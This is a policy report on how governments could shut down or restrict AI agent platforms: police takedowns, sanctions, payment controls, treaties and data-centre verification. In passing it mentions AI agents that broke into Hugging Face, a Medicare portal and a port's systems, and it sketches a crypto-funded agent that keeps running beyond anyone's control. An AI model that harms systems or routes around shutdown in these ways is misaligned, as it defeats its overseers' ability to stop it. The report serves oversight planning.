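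| United States, civilian agencies | DeepSeek | Order to agencies | Depends on each agency | Government devices and networks | Everyone else, and the published weights |
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT | Data protection order | About a day to block, four weeks to restore | People in Italy | VPN users |
| EU, since August 2026 | General-purpose models | Commission request under the AI Act, backed by fines | Probably months | 27 member states | Downloaded open-weight models |
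| Amazon v. Perplexity | Comet's shopping agent | Computer-crime law, in a private lawsuit | Four months to a first order, then on hold | One website | Agents with no company to sue |

The quick results in the table all came from ordering a company to switch off something it ran itself. None of these cases shows a government stopping a self-hosted agent on a private computer, and the June order didn't cover that. Reddie points out that open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication.

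### How much time a shutdown buys

If a government switches off the best hosted model and keeps it off, attackers have to wait until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months.

By these figures, permanently shutting down Fable 5 on its release date, June 9, would have kept its abilities from the public until some time between early September 2026 and early February 2027. The actual shutdown lasted 18 days, about a fifth of the shortest estimate, and delayed attackers who wanted those abilities by less than three weeks.

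The estimates are rough and predate the model. They measure general ability, and hacking skill may spread faster or slower. For the exploit in Amazon's report there was no lag, because Kimi K2.7 could already write it. Developers of open-weight models may fall further behind if they can't get enough computing power, which is one aim of chip export controls. Or they may catch up by distilling a leading model while it is on sale, in which case shutting that model down early would slow them a little.

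A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The June order took Mythos 5 away from those defenders as well, and the first of them got it back after two weeks.

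## Can police forces shut down online services together? The record of joint takedowns

Anthropic obeyed the June order because it is a lawful company with a business to protect. People who rent out hacking tools to criminals would ignore such an order, so governments send the police instead. A hacking service's servers, web address and victims are usually in different countries, so several police forces have to act together. They can take a service offline in a day, but where researchers have measured the results, attacks usually returned to their old level within three months.

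### How a joint takedown works

Suppose a man in Portugal charges $50 a month for access to an AI agent that breaks into company networks. He bought his web address from an American company and keeps his servers in a Dutch data centre.

The police first need evidence that the service is criminal, because a site that claims to sell security testing may really be selling it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers made test purchases in a campaign that began in 2022 against websites that sell cyberattacks. Investigators in the countries involved then compare their evidence, with help from two EU agencies. Europol, the police agency, passes information between national forces, analyses data and traces money. Eurojust, its counterpart for prosecutors and judges, brings the authorities together to plan the operation (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*,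 2026). Neither agency can arrest anyone, so national police make the arrests.

Prosecutors also have to agree which country will charge whom. That depends on where the suspect lives, which country has the best evidence and whether his own country would extradite him. In this example, Portugal would probably prosecute the man, while the Netherlands and the United States dealt with his servers and web address.

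Portuguese police can't seize a server in the Netherlands, however, and Dutch police can't seize it just because a Portuguese colleague phones to ask. Portugal has to send a formal request for mutual legal assistance that sets out the suspected crime, the evidence and what Portugal wants done. Dutch authorities check the request against their own law and, where necessary, get a court order. A standard form speeds this up within the EU. A request to the United States passes through the justice ministries of both countries and can take many months.

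Police then make the seizures at the same time, because an operator with an hour's warning can copy his data and wipe the servers. In the campaign Vu and colleagues studied, American companies such as the web address registrar Namecheap suspended the sites' addresses and redirected visitors to a police page. Officers elsewhere arrested suspects the same day.

After a takedown, the police warn victims and look for customers. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes how police passed stolen passwords to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their details. In an earlier case, police used a seized database to find people who had paid for access to hijacked computers. A criminal agent service would probably keep even more revealing records, because customers would have to type in what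 they wanted the agent to do.

### From Emotet to Operation Endgame

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers and redirected the infected computers to machines the police controlled. New versions of Emotet were spreading again about ten months later.

LockBit rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2024 police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, seized 34 of its servers and took over its website. They also arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine, but LockBit had a new site within a week. American prosecutors later charged a Russian citizen with running the group, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens.

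Operation Endgame, which has run in several phases since May 2024, targets the malware that criminals use to get into a computer before installing ransomware or stealing passwords. The figures come from the operation's own announcements, Eurojust and, for the first phase, Fortune (2024).

| Phase | Servers | Domains | Arrests and warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia |
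| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | International warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | One arrest, in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | None announced |

Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States took part in both the first and latest phases. Belgium and Canada also joined the latest phase. In June 2026 the police and their private partners also cleaned 14,971 infected websites and recovered 27 million stolen logins.

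The table lists what the police seized but not how much crime they prevented, and nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of that for Endgame. There are signs that the effect was limited, since the 2025 phase partly targeted groups that had re-emerged after the 2024 one. The small number of arrests is also discouraging, because people who remain free can rent new servers. Endgame links SocGholish, one of the June targets, to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp, and Western police can't search homes in Russia.

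### The market for rented attacks

Researchers know much more about booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. They pay perhaps $20 a month and choose a target, and the booter's machines carry out the attack.

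Booters resemble hosted agent platforms more closely than any other service police have taken down. The customer needs no skill, the provider runs the infrastructure, and small sellers often resell the capacity of larger ones, much as many agent platforms rent their models. But running a booter is illegal in most countries, while most agent platforms are lawful.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, studied police actions up to 2019 using two sets of data. One came from honeypots, decoy servers that attackers mistook for machines they could use to bounce traffic at a victim. The other came from the booters' own websites, many of which display a running total of attacks to impress customers. Operators could have faked these totals, but the number of new attacks they showed fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

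Attack numbers also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the police, such as school holidays. The researchers therefore fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary a lot, to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of each police action

The estimated effect of the FBI's operation in December 2018 was −0.393, which corresponds to roughly a third fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

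Vu and colleagues used the same method for two later waves, with more data. They had two sets of honeypots, attack alerts from the security company Netscout, and weekly totals from 207 booters. They also ran the page that police redirected the seized addresses to, so they could watch customers arrive and try to get in. The table combines the main results of both studies.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
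|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

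The figure for December 2022 may overstate the takedown's effect. In some of the data, attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the 2018 operation using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary fall.

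The results also differed by country. The 2018 operation had no significant effect on attacks in France, perhaps because French customers used French-language booters and missed the news. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation. A government that joins a crackdown on criminal agents should expect some of them to attack its networks.

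### How the booters came back

The December 2022 operation took down 48 booters, about half of those then running. Twenty-five of the 48 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Their operators bought new web addresses, often the old name with a different ending, and gave customers free days to make up for the interruption. In May 2023 police took down 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, typically in under two days.

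This was possible because the police had mostly seized web addresses and left the systems behind them running. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) notes that the misconfigured servers booters use to amplify traffic probably stayed online after the 2018 operation. One operator had registered a spare address in advance, and its site was among the world's million most visited three days after the seizure.

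Operators also moved out of reach. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second. This small-scale leakage took less than five months. In the first wave, the police left one booter to local authorities because both its address and its servers were outside the United States. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

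The takedowns still hurt the sites they targeted. The returning booters drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and 23 of the 48 seized in December never returned. One operator told his customers that the income was illegal and too risky, and another put his source code up for sale. But the total number of attacks recovered while visits to the seized booters stayed low, so attackers evidently found other ways to attack.

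Repeating the operation has limited benefit. Even if each wave reduced attacks for six weeks, police would need eight or nine waves a year to keep them down, and the second wave had no measurable effect. Police have continued the takedowns. They seized 27 more booters in December 2024, and in April 2026 they took 53 domains and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop, according to headlines collected by the security company Aviatrix.

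Some cheaper measures did as well as the raids. HackForums closed its booter market after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, and attacks stayed down for longer than after any of the seizures. The NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling young people in Britain who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. For six months, attacks on Britain stopped growing while attacks on the United States kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

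Police can also make customers distrust the whole market. When the authorities closed AlphaBay, a hidden market for drugs and other illegal goods, in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. The NCA adapted the idea in 2022 by setting up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them about the law. The fake sites had about 7,000 visits in two months, and people on hacking forums began telling each other to stay away from such sites. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Cambridge group's summary of its own research, argues that police should aim to keep users from ever seeing the market as stable, rather than try to end it with a single operation.

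If investigators secretly took over an agent service, they would see every customer's instructions. But they would also be running the service, so they would have to decide what to do when a customer told an agent to break into a hospital's computers.

### The conventions behind the requests

Countries can help each other without a treaty, but treaties specify which crimes to cover and how quickly to respond. The main one is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which 30 countries signed in Budapest in 2001. Its members must criminalize acts such as breaking into computers and damaging data. They must also run a 24-hour contact point, and can ask each other to preserve data before it disappears. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including the United States.

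A newer protocol to the treaty would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for a customer's details or the owner of a web address, which would save months in a case like the Portuguese one. But of the 52 countries that had signed the protocol, only four had ratified it, and it needs five to take effect.

Russia and China are not members. Lawfare reports that Russia took part in the negotiations but then objected to a provision it thought weakened its control over evidence on its territory. Russia pressed instead for a United Nations treaty, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

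By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN cybercrime convention, but only three had ratified it, out of the 40 needed for it to take effect, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China, Russia, Britain, Australia and Canada have signed, but the United States has not.

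In the earlier example, an American freight broker's agent brought the port of Ningbo to a halt. Neither convention would currently help Chinese investigators with that case, because the United States belongs to one and China has signed the other. They would have to use a bilateral agreement on legal assistance from 2000, if the US government was willing to cooperate.

The UN convention goes further than the older one in some respects. According to Lawfare, a state can claim jurisdiction over an offence that harmed one of its citizens, wherever it happened. Governments must also share electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison in the requesting country. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Techdirt (2025), warns that in many countries such crimes include peaceful protest, investigative journalism and criticism of the government.

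### When the act is a crime in only one country

The main protection against such requests is dual criminality, the rule that a state helps with a foreign case only if the act would also be a crime under its own law. The text of the UN convention, as the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces it, treats the rule as satisfied if the act is a crime in both states, even if they put the offence in different categories.

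This is no obstacle for the Portuguese hacking service, since selling break-ins is a crime in Portugal, the Netherlands and the United States. But suppose Australia made it a crime to run an agent platform without a licence, with a maximum sentence of five years, and an unlicensed American company served Australian customers from Virginia. Australia could charge the company's directors, but if it asked the United States to seize the servers, American officials could reply that nobody had broken American law. Australia could still have its own internet providers block the site.

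The dual criminality rule also protects people whom a joint crackdown might harm, such as the Chinese exiles in the earlier example who publish leaked police files. If Beijing asked for their names, American officials could refuse because publishing such files is generally not a crime in the United States. Any agreement that waived the rule to make closing platforms easier would remove this protection unless it made an exception for speech.

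Governments could overcome the obstacle by passing the same criminal law. The Budapest Convention did this for hacking, and a similar agreement could make it a crime to keep running a platform after a court has ordered its suspension. That offence would be narrow and easy to prove. But every important host country would have to pass the law, or platforms would move to countries that hadn't.

The crime also usually requires intent, and the freight broker only asked about late ships. Azerbaijan signed the UN convention with a reservation that illegal access is a crime only if someone gets past security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. The agent did get past a password to obtain data, but it is unclear whether a court could attribute that purpose to the broker or to the company that runs the platform.

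Some governments want to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention before it takes effect. Russia has proposed covering criminal uses of AI, and China wants to cover the deliberate spread of false information with AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. China would also allow companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services to be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that customers were using their services for crime.

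Under a "should have known" standard, an agent platform that ignored repeated warnings about its agents might be committing a crime, so police in other countries could ask for help against it. The standard could also frighten a small platform into spying on all its customers.

Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies whatever technology an offender uses, so it covers hacking with an agent. They are probably right about deliberate crimes, but a gap remains in cases like the broker's. Propp writes that UN members will consider in January whether to negotiate a protocol.

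### Which agent services police could close

The Portuguese service is the easiest target because it is criminal almost everywhere and depends on servers that police can seize. Police could close it within a day, but judging by the booters' record, it would have about an even chance of coming back. An operator with capable agents could probably rebuild faster than the booters did, since the agents could set up new servers.

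If the operator rented his model from a lawful developer, however, the police could do better by asking the developer to close his account. He would then need a new supplier as well as a new address. His dependence on a supplier would resemble the wholesale side of the booter market, where ten suppliers provided 97% of the resold attacks that Vu and colleagues recorded. An operator who ran an open-weight model on his own servers would not depend on a developer in this way.

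| Service | A crime where it is hosted? | What police could do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hosted service with a rented model | Yes | Seize servers and addresses, have the developer cut it off |
| Criminal hosted service with an open-weight model | Yes | Seize servers and addresses, repeatedly |
| Lawful hosted platform with some criminal customers | No | Get court orders for the customers' records |
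| A developer's internal tests | Usually not | Investigate after harm, if there is evidence of intent or another offence |
| Self-hosted agent | Only if the user commits a crime with it | Find and arrest users one at a time |

Most of the platforms in the policy debate are in the third row. Police can pursue a criminal who uses one, and the platform's records will often help them, but they have no grounds for seizing the platform. A regulator would have to order its suspension, and a regulator's powers normally end at the border. A suspension would also deter users less than the booter takedowns did. Some booter customers stayed away because they had learned they were breaking the law, but people who use a lawful agent to book flights have no such reason and would look for ways to regain access.

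Self-hosted agents would require the most police work. In December 2016, forces from 13 countries spent five days pursuing people who had bought DDoS attacks, arresting 34 and questioning or cautioning 101. Police could look up those buyers in the records of DDoS-for-hire services, but someone who downloads free agent software and runs it at home leaves no such customer record.

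## Do payment controls and sanctions reach what police cannot?

An operator whose servers are in a country that ignores foreign police still has to get money from customers. If those customers live in Germany or Canada, they pay through banks that obey German or Canadian law, so those governments can stop the payments without help from the operator's government, even where police takedowns fail. Governments have used such controls against terrorist financing, online casinos and a privacy tool for cryptocurrency. The controls have worked well on banks, other governments and cautious customers, but much less well on people willing to break the law.

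### How an order becomes a declined payment

Suppose the Portuguese hacking service from the earlier example moves to a country that never extradites anyone. When a customer in Toronto pays by card, the request goes to the seller's bank or payment processor, then through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to her own bank. If her bank approves, the money goes back to the seller by the same route, but any of these companies can refuse the payment.

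A government can order its banks to refuse a whole category of payments, or it can put one seller on a sanctions list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list. When OFAC adds a name, Americans must stop dealing with that person or company and freeze any of its property they hold. Banks load the name into software that checks their customers and payments. Cryptocurrency exchanges block transfers from the seller's addresses.

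Foreign banks often comply with US sanctions too. A dollar payment between two of them usually passes through accounts they hold at American banks, called correspondent accounts, and the US government can cut a bank off from these accounts if it helps a sanctioned seller. If the EU, Britain and Japan also sanctioned the seller, they would make it harder for the seller to collect euros, pounds and yen.

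This pressure does not reach payments that stay inside the uncooperative country. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, but Russians could still use their cards in local shops because a Russian system processed domestic payments. Foreign sanctions would likewise have little effect on a Russian agent service with Russian customers. Payment controls are also too slow to stop an agent that is already inside a port's database.

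### How a non-binding list becomes a penalty

Sanctions work better when banks everywhere check their customers. To spread such checks, the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under one of them, governments should make banks verify who their customers are. The standards are not legally binding. The FATF has only about 40 members, but FATF (2026) puts its wider network at more than 200 jurisdictions.

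Members review each other using teams of about five experts. A team reads a country's laws, visits for roughly ten working days and drafts a report, which the members discuss at least 27 weeks later (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). The current round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. It puts more weight than earlier rounds on whether the laws work in practice.

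The FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by an agreed date, as FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains. The black list names countries that have done too little or won't cooperate. The FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against a country on the black list, but grey-listing does not formally restrict anyone's payments.

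Banks penalize the countries on the FATF's list, as Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explained in a 2023 talk transcribed by the UCLA Burkle Center. National laws require banks to look harder at risky customers, and regulators fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. The laws don't specify exactly which customers are risky, so banks use the FATF's list, which they can defend to a regulator. A furniture exporter in a newly listed country may wait longer for her money, pay higher fees or lose her foreign bank altogether. Her own bank also loses business, so it presses the government to change the law. Morse calls this "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

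Lagarda and Verastegui estimated what a grey-listing costs. They assembled quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed at some point. In simplified form, their model is

flow = constant + δ × (grey-listed or not) + domestic conditions + global conditions + error

where δ is the effect of the listing. A country's flows also depend on American interest rates, commodity prices, its credit rating and much else, so they used machine learning to choose which of these conditions to control for. They found that money coming into a country from abroad fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing. A country that produces $20 billion a quarter would therefore lose $260 million to $520 million in a quarter.

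Banks may reduce their business with a country before it is listed, because news of a bad review spreads. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also looked for a sudden drop when the list was published, and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They attribute it to banks' automated systems, which typically change a country's risk rating only when the official list appears. After the FATF removed a country from the list, its inflows recovered by only 40–70%, probably because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them.

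Estimates vary a lot. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an earlier working paper for the International Monetary Fund, put the fall at 7.6% of GDP, three to six times as much, using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Other researchers tested four measures of financial flows, including bank lending and foreign direct investment, and found no significant correlation with listing. They suggest that banks rely more on commercial services that check individual customers. If they are right, governments have been changing their laws partly out of fear of a financial penalty that listing rarely brings.

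Governments have changed their laws. Morse compared how quickly countries on and off the FATF's list adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. Within 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25% of the unlisted countries. Yet in 2009, none of the listed countries had such a law, while about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed did.

The FATF chose the countries with the worst gaps and told each one what to fix, so the instructions and the embarrassment may explain some of the change seen in this comparison. But the countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest, which suggests that financial pressure contributed. It is much less clear whether the laws reduced crime. Morse said that nobody has good data on money laundering. She also said that countries with strong laws suffer fewer terrorist attacks, but that this doesn't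 prove the laws are the reason.

The method also hurts bystanders. Compliance costs are one reason international banks have left small, poor countries. Morse said that for a while no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru.

### Tornado Cash: sanctions on software nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a set of programs that people use to hide where money came from on Ethereum, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, an observer has one chance in a thousand of guessing whose money a particular withdrawal is. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change or stop the programs, and since then nobody has been able to switch them off without altering Ethereum itself.

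On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that holds users' money without any company in charge of it. OFAC had never sanctioned such a program before. It said people had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion, and warned foreign banks that they could lose their American correspondent accounts if they knowingly provided significant services to the program.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, measured what happened next. Because Ethereum is public, the study could count every deposit and withdrawal from January 2020 to December 2023.

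| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 |

Transactions fell by 72% overall and stayed low, probably in large part for two reasons. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users had to know how to reach the programs without them, and some exchanges began blocking transfers involving the sanctioned addresses.

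Many users withdrew their deposits right after the sanctions were announced, but the pools slowly filled again. Three of the four pools that Brownworth and colleagues studied held more ether on average after the sanctions than before. The fourth, which took deposits of 100 ether and was the most useful for hiding large sums, held about 4,300 ether less.

The companies that process Ethereum transactions were also slow to react. Specialists called builders gather pending transactions into blocks, which other participants then add to the record. Several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year. In August 2023 a federal judge upheld the sanctions, and within weeks builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. A single large builder, Titan Builder, then handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions, although it built only about a tenth of Ethereum's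 blocks. One willing builder was enough, because users whose payments the others ignored only had to wait for Titan's next block. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned 15–23% less in user fees than others, and Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the holdouts acted on principle rather than for money.

These figures probably overstate what sanctions could do to an AI agent. Tornado Cash hides its users among one another, so each user who leaves makes it less useful to the rest, whereas an agent works equally well however few people run it. However, the sanctions mainly bound Americans, and a joint listing by many governments might have reduced use further.

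Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them. The sanctions rested on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using, which nobody can do with a program that nobody can change. The judges noted that North Korean hackers could keep using such a program whatever OFAC did. They held that the unchangeable programs were not property and that OFAC had exceeded its powers, and they left it to Congress to update the law. Their reasoning doesn't protect software that somebody can still alter. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

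Prosecutors had more success against the people who wrote the code. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or violate sanctions. The programs kept running throughout, so the prosecutions could at most discourage others from writing similar ones.

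### Online gambling and the limits of trade law

In October 2006 the United States tried to stop online gambling by blocking payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for illegal online bets, and required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking them. Card networks already gave every merchant a category code, so a bank can decline every payment that carries 7995, the code for betting.

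Within a few weeks, the payment ban drove out the most law-abiding companies, which had something to lose by staying. PartyGaming, a large operator listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking American customers, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and took over much of its business. According to the prosecutors who charged their founders in 2011, the two companies got payments past the banks by disguising bets as purchases from fake online shops that claimed to sell jewellery or golf balls. Only those charges, four and a half years after the ban, pushed out the remaining companies.

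By then the United States had also lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that licensed many gambling websites, complained in 2003 about older American laws against remote betting. The United States had promised in a 1990s agreement on trade in services to open its market for recreational services, and the WTO's judges read this to include gambling. In 2005 they accepted that a country may ban online betting to protect public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it treated foreigners equally, because a federal statute seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The 2006 payment ban also exempted horse racing.

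Congress didn't change the law. The US government announced in 2007 that it would withdraw its WTO commitment on gambling, and offered the EU and others better access to different markets as compensation. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, the United States proposed $500,000, and arbitrators settled on $21 million. Because Antigua buys too little from the United States for tariffs to hurt, the arbitrators let it stop protecting American copyrights and other intellectual property up to that value. The WTO gave final permission in January 2013, but Antigua doesn't seem to have used it, and the American market stayed closed to its gambling websites.

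Trade law therefore puts some pressure on governments to treat foreign and domestic companies alike, though a large country can ignore it without serious harm. The pressure has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can now usually avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case.

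A joint ban on agent platforms would raise the same problem if it let each member's own companies keep offering the same product. Many countries have promised to open their markets to foreign computer services, which probably include hosted agents. The safest course would be to apply the same tests to every platform, for example by banning any that fails to report break-ins. A list that happened to contain only Chinese companies would invite a complaint, although the governments could also argue that they were protecting their essential security.

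### Subscriptions

A hosted platform that sells subscriptions abroad is in much the same position as an online casino. If it wants investors and a reputable bank, it will probably withdraw from a country that bans payments to it, as PartyGaming did. A criminal platform will instead try to disguise its payments.

Banks would also find payments for agents harder to recognise than payments for gambling. A subscription to an agent platform would probably carry the same general code for software or digital goods as accounting programs and games. Card networks could create a new code, but it might be unclear whether it applied to a company that added an agent to its email service. Until such questions were settled, governments would have to list platforms by name. A listed platform could then return under another name, as the websites that rented out cyberattacks did after police seized their addresses.

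Some platforms don't depend on customers' payments. An intelligence agency could fund one as a cover for its own hacking, and a company could give an agent away to attract users to its other products.

### Cloud bills

A platform also has to pay for computers and often for a model. Sanctions can do more damage by cutting off these suppliers than by blocking customers' payments, because they forbid suppliers from providing the service as well as from taking the money. If OFAC listed a foreign platform that rented American servers and an American model, its agents would stop as soon as the suppliers closed its accounts, even if it had enough savings to keep running for a while without customers' payments.

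The platform might still rent computing power through a reseller or a shell company, or buy it from suppliers in its own country. Cloud companies can't refuse sanctioned customers they don't recognise, so governments could require them to verify their customers as banks do. The FATF is a possible model for spreading that duty to other countries. A group of governments could agree on minimum standards for agent platforms, such as prompt incident reports and a way to suspend a dangerous agent. Their experts would review one another's countries and publish a list of those that let platforms ignore the standards. Cloud companies, model developers and banks would then check customers from listed countries more closely.

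The list would need to be backed by penalties. Banks take notice of the FATF because their regulators fine them for careless checks, and few cloud companies face anything similar. It would work best on countries that need foreign suppliers more than the suppliers need them. If an international body criticised the United States, a cloud company would be unlikely to treat all its American customers as suspect, yet American companies ran the agents behind the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins. The list would also work slowly. Morse measured changes in the law over five years, and today's agents will be long out of date by then.

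### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that combining AI agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency could create unstoppable autonomous agents.

Suppose a man gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet holding $2,000 and lets it pay $50 a month for a server, in payments that banks would not see. If the agent runs a small open-weight model on that server, it could keep working for 40 months, even if he lost interest or went to prison.

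But the agent would still need somewhere to run, and the server company could switch it off. That makes it much easier to stop than Tornado Cash, whose programs run on Ethereum itself. Running a large language model on Ethereum would be far too expensive. If the agent's wallet holds stablecoins, which are digital coins that a company promises to exchange for dollars, the company can usually freeze them. Circle, which issues one of the largest stablecoins, froze coins at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses in August 2022. Nobody can freeze ether this way, although an exchange can refuse to accept it.

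The Fifth Circuit's ruling probably wouldn't stop OFAC from listing an agent's wallet. Whoever has the wallet's key can spend the money and keep others from spending it, so the wallet looks like ordinary property. The law is less clear if the agent made the wallet itself and no person has the key. An AI agent is not a foreign country or national, so OFAC would then have to identify one with an interest in the money.

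Payment controls have the least effect on someone who runs an agent and an open-weight model on his own desktop computer, because the only company he still has to pay is his electricity supplier.

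## Could states check that others comply?

How much governments can verify depends heavily on what they promise each other. They can already confirm that a named service has gone offline. With several years of development, they could probably monitor large data centres. But the main proposals offer no reliable way to check that nobody anywhere is running a forbidden agent. A foreign inspector would have trouble finding one on a desktop computer, because nothing about the machine looks unusual from outside.

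### What there would be to check

If the United States promised China to keep a hosted platform offline after its agents damaged a port, a Chinese official could try to log in, ask former customers whether their agents still ran, and report back the same day. These checks would show only that the public service had closed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that checks of public products miss anything an organisation runs only for itself, such as systems for cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running internally at OpenAI, so an official who tried every product OpenAI sold would not have found them.

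A promise that no large data centre runs banned agents is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues break the job down into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

1. Operators have truthfully declared what their chips did.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre is missing from the declarations.

If all four are true, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They mostly leave out smaller uses, partly because checking them would intrude on consumer hardware.

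A promise that nobody runs such agents anywhere would also cover those smaller uses, including on office servers and gaming computers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the institute behind the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that controlling all the hardware that could run a model is probably infeasible if consumer machines are powerful enough.

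### Six ways to monitor a data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims, so verification could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Early versions exist, but probably aren't secure against a determined state |
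| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | More computation than the operator declared | Needs better analysis methods, and computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Could start soon |
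| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Already in use |

The chip features would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every model the chip runs. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

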